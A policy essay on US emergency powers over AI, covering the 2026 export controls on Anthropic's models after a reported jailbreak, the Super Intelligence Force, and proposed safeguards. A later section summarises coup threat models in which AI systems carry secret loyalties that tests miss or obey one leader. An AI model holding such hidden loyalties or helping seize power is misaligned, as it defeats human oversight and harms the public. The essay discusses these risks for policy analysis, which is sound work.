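The National Emergencies Act of 1976 mainly sets out the procedure for using emergency powers that other statutes grant. Declaring a national emergency makes more than a hundred of these powers available to the president, who must name the ones he is using. One of them allows military construction that Congress has not approved. Trump used it in 2019 for a wall on the Mexican border, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* recommended using it to build secure data centres for the Pentagon. In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because of the energy that new technology would need. To halt civilian AI research, a president would have to rely on a broad reading of a statute written for another purpose.

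Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 more than any other emergency law. It allows them to block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but only to meet a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The theft of American models by Chinese spies would meet that condition much more easily than an accident in a Californian laboratory. IEEPA also exempts the exchange of information, and a company could argue that a model's weights are information. Trump based many of his 2025 tariffs on IEEPA, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs.

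Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, once depended on IEEPA too. The old export statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under a declared emergency until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The Commerce Department can now impose controls under ordinary law. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the department can restrict what a company shares with foreign staff in its own offices.

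State governors have their own emergency powers. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many state emergency statutes cover any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, many governors can suspend regulatory laws, restrict movement and commandeer private property. They could presumably use these powers to close a data centre in their own state, but the company might be able to move its work elsewhere.

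### The case for an emergency

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 article in The New Republic, proposed that the president declare a national emergency over AI. It used 5% as a rough estimate of the chance that AI would exterminate humanity, and noted that many people would refuse to cross a road if they had a 5% chance of dying on the way. It argued that the profit motive would prevent companies from pausing on their own, so the decision should lie with officials who had sworn to defend the Constitution. As a precedent, it cited Einstein's decision to write to Roosevelt about the bomb rather than to private industry.

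Under the proposal, the president would appoint directors to the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The government would pay these directors, who could not vote but could read every internal document about AI development. They would report regularly on the risks, and the president would pass their reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the directors found continuing dangers and the defense secretary reviewed their findings. Congress could override it at any time.

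Much of this is modest. The directors resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed three years later, and a government that knew more about the companies could better judge whether to order a pause.

The legal argument is weaker. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court barred President Truman from seizing the steel industry during the Korean War without congressional approval. The article argues that steel did not threaten the existence of the state, and that its plan would leave the AI companies in private hands. But a greater danger does not show that the president may act without Congress, which was the issue in the steel case. The article also suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861 over imprisonment without judicial review. This undermines the article's safeguards,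 since a president who ignored the courts might also ignore the expiry date.

By 2026, advocates of state control could point to actual attacks by AI systems. In *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Leicht notes that states have repeatedly taken control of technologies powerful enough to threaten them, from tanks to supercomputers. He expects today's most dangerous AI capabilities to reach home computers eventually unless somebody intervenes, and concludes that governments will take control whether people like it or not. He fears that power will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, so he wants security measures that also distribute some of that power.

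Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Security is probably the best case for federal intervention, because a company whose model is stolen bears only part of the harm. The government could also help guard a laboratory without deciding which models the public may use. Theft by a foreign government is also the kind of threat Congress wrote IEEPA to address.

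On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. As a senator, he had no emergency powers to invoke. The Cato Institute worried that such language could lead people to ignore a real AI emergency later. That is possible, but Sanders was asking Congress for safeguards. Legislation is the main alternative to emergency powers, so his speech was, if anything, an argument against leaving the matter to the president.

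### What the government did in 2026

The year's first conflict was over Anthropic's limits on how the government could use its AI. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute about using AI for mass surveillance or to control weapons without human involvement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Amodei said in February that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described a continuing fight in the federal courts. A supply-chain designation restricts government contracting and does not depend on an emergency. If the Pentagon had invoked the Defense Production Act, it would have used a law made for wartime production to remove a developer's safeguards.

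On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Trump cited no particular statute, and the law website Just Security pointed out that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority.

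Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls both to AI models and to access to them.

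The reason for the order was a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon told the government it had found a way to give Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic shut off access to both models for all customers.

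On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls, as Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

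According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the department imposed the controls under a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It therefore needed no declared emergency. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to.

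OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order had called for, but declined to publish the document. In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could see it.

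On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists its other members as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also consider how to improve the response to AI incidents under existing authorities.

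The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out that Trump has not said what powers the Force will have, so for now the Force is a coordinating committee. Its purpose is closer to racing than to restraint. Trump told it to make sure America continues to lead, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Defense Production Act came up again in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia during a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as leverage to get him back. One unnamed official said the Pentagon could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects.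 A Pentagon official denied that any such conversation took place.

| Action in 2026 | Legal basis | Emergency power? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Government contracting rules | No |
| Executive order of 2 June | No particular statute | No |
| Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export Control Reform Act | No |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request that OpenAI accepted | No |
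| Unpublished framework | The order of 2 June; nominally voluntary | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over his own officials | No |
| Reported pressure on Nvidia | Defense Production Act, never invoked | Not used |

None of the government's measures was legally an emergency measure, so the one that most resembled a use of emergency power, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, was not subject to even the weak limits on declared emergencies. A president who declares a national emergency has to publish the declaration, tell Congress which statutes he is using and renew the declaration every year. The Commerce Department only had to send the letter, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies.

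### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps taken in 2026 together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and approves the public release. OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" limit two weeks after the government had forced its competitor's models off the market. The think tank imagines a president giving the latest model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but because the framework is unpublished, outsiders might never learn of a real one.

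The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, said that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which resulted in an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS). If he is right, the government's earlier reluctance to regulate made its eventual intervention cruder. This gives some support to Bostrom's view that people should build controls in calm times to avoid worse ones in a panic.

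A defender of the government could argue that the controls worked. The Center for American Progress concedes that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. According to an unnamed source in The AZB, Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass and dealt with the weaknesses that regulators had found. The controls then ended after less than three weeks. Defenders of exceptional measures promise that they will end once the problem is fixed, though such measures seldom end so quickly.

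But the government kept the power to do it again. According to the Cato Institute, Michael has said that the administration would probably use export controls against another company that does not "cooperate". Cato objects that nobody has published what cooperation means, officials need not explain their decisions, and companies have nowhere to appeal. Such a threat has no expiry date and can influence every AI company for years, even if the government never acts on it.

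### How AI could enlarge presidential power

Emergency powers over AI might become more dangerous once the government has powerful AI of its own. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on the website of the Institute for Law and AI, describes five ways in which AI could strengthen the presidency:

- AI attacks on power grids, banks or water systems would give presidents repeated reasons to claim emergency powers.
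- Automated surveillance could detect every violation of a law, so officials would no longer have to choose which cases deserve their time.
- A president could flood social media with messages that AI has written for each citizen.
- Military AI would be hard to oversee, because its reasoning is opaque and the government keeps its use secret.
- AI could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the civil service, which is now too large for anyone to control in detail.

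Rozenshtein thinks none of this requires AGI. In his example, a foreign adversary attacks critical infrastructure, and within hours the president invokes IEEPA and the Defense Production Act. AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis ends in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the surveillance, and the next emergency adds to it.

He argues that emergencies used to be rare and temporary, and that AI will make them permanent. This is hard to reconcile with his own count of more than 40 national emergencies in force when he spoke. He also expects judges to defer to the president, as they usually have. Judges did not defer in the steel case or the ruling on tariffs, but a court can take months to stop an action the president took in an afternoon.

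Rozenshtein's points about enforcement and the civil service are more original. A government normally needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse, delay or tell a journalist. AI can reduce the number of people in a position to do this. Rozenshtein says that in one Pentagon programme, 20 people with AI now do work that once took 2,000.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, focuses on how AI could help a very small group seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to take part or stand aside, but AI might do their work instead. The report identifies three main dangers. A leader could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Somebody could give widely used systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. Or a few people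 could have sole access to systems that plan, persuade or hack far better than anyone else's.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so any estimate of its probability is a judgment. But the report helps explain why the disputes of 2026 matter. When officials secretly choose the only customers for the most capable model, they create something close to exclusive access, even if their motive is security. A company that refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance or autonomous weapons may be withholding a tool that a coup would need, and the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to override the refusal.

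The company's own leaders might instead seize power, and a government able to take control of the model would then be a valuable protection. The report therefore recommends that several institutions share access to powerful systems, and that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Developers should also build systems that refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. These remedies would constrain both presidents and chief executives, so they are better than moving control from one to the other.

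### How long emergency powers last

The Roman dictatorship is the classic example of a temporary emergency power. In the early and middle Republic, the Romans appointed each dictator to do a particular task, often to fight a war, and limited his term to six months. The limit held for about three centuries. After a long period without dictators, Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The limit had worked while other Romans could enforce it, but they could not enforce it against a commander whose army was more loyal to him than to the Republic. An army of AI systems loyal to one leader would pose the same problem.

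American emergencies begin more easily and last longer. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 in effect in October 2025, the oldest dating from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. The emergency that kept export controls in force after 2001 also continued for years after Congress passed a permanent law to replace it.

Most of these emergencies maintain sanctions on foreigners, and many members of Congress support the sanctions, so the problem is less serious than the number alone suggests. But the emergencies show that an expiry date achieves little when the president can extend an emergency by signing a notice. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019 when Congress voted to end his border emergency.

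How long an emergency lasts depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. If a president could keep an emergency in force indefinitely and had a 5% chance of ending it in any given year, it would last 20 years on average. If it lapsed unless Congress voted each year to renew it, and Congress did so 60% of the time, it would last two and a half years on average.

The states offer the best evidence that people can take back emergency powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also adopted limits. The Cato Institute regrets that these reforms came only after governors had used the powers and the debate had become partisan.

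Emergency powers over AI may be harder to end than those used during Covid. Lockdowns affected nearly everyone, so voters had a reason to care when they ended. Few people would notice if a restriction on five companies, or a secret arrangement with them, continued for another year. Governments could also see Covid infections and deaths fall, whereas nobody knows what would show that the danger from AI was over. If researchers need decades to learn how to align a superintelligence, an emergency power would either expire before they succeeded or become, in effect, permanent. Emergency powers therefore suit a sudden crisis, such as a swarm of AI agents attacking hospitals, much better than the long effort to make AI safe, which requires ordinary legislation.

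### Which safeguards would help

The Cato Institute wants states to set rules for AI emergencies before one happens. A governor would need objective findings to declare an emergency, such as confirmation by an independent technical body that AI had disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety or an AI company's internal warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each later renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

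Requiring independent experts to confirm an AI emergency could prevent many false alarms. In an invented example, a real emergency has a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, and officials declare an emergency in 90% of such cases. In years without a real emergency, they have a 20% chance of declaring one anyway, out of panic or ambition. Only 19% of declarations are justified. If experts must also agree, and they confirm 90% of real emergencies and 10% of false ones, the justified share rises to 68%. But officials would then respond to 81% of real emergencies instead of 90%, and the ones they missed could be catastrophic. It seems better to let officials act at once and make them stop if the experts do not confirm the emergency within days.

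The experts would have to be independent, because a president who can influence them can also influence whether they find an emergency. The obvious federal candidate is a small Commerce Department centre that assesses AI models, but its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

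Emergency powers over AI are easier to defend if their scope is narrow. Officials may need to disconnect a data centre, suspend access to a model or preserve evidence, but they do not need to suspend unrelated laws or choose a company's customers. Cato would exclude commandeering property from these powers altogether. That may go too far, because taking over the computers a rogue system runs on might be the quickest way to stop it. A law could allow this for a few days, with compensation and a judge's approval.

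Requiring the legislature to renew emergency powers is probably the most valuable safeguard, because the powers end unless a majority votes to keep them. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. According to Lau and colleagues, the midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Those votes will be enough to refuse a renewal but not to override a veto. Renewal votes can still go wrong, because a frightened legislature may approve almost anything and a divided one may let a necessary power lapse.

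The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict an AI model. It wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply to every such restriction, whatever legal authority the president uses. A rule limited to declared emergencies would not have covered the letter to Anthropic. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. If a 14-day limit had been in place, the controls on Anthropic would have expired on June 26, the day the government began to relax them. The administration would then have had to publish its reasons and persuade Congress to extend the controls, or negotiate with Anthropic without a ban in force.
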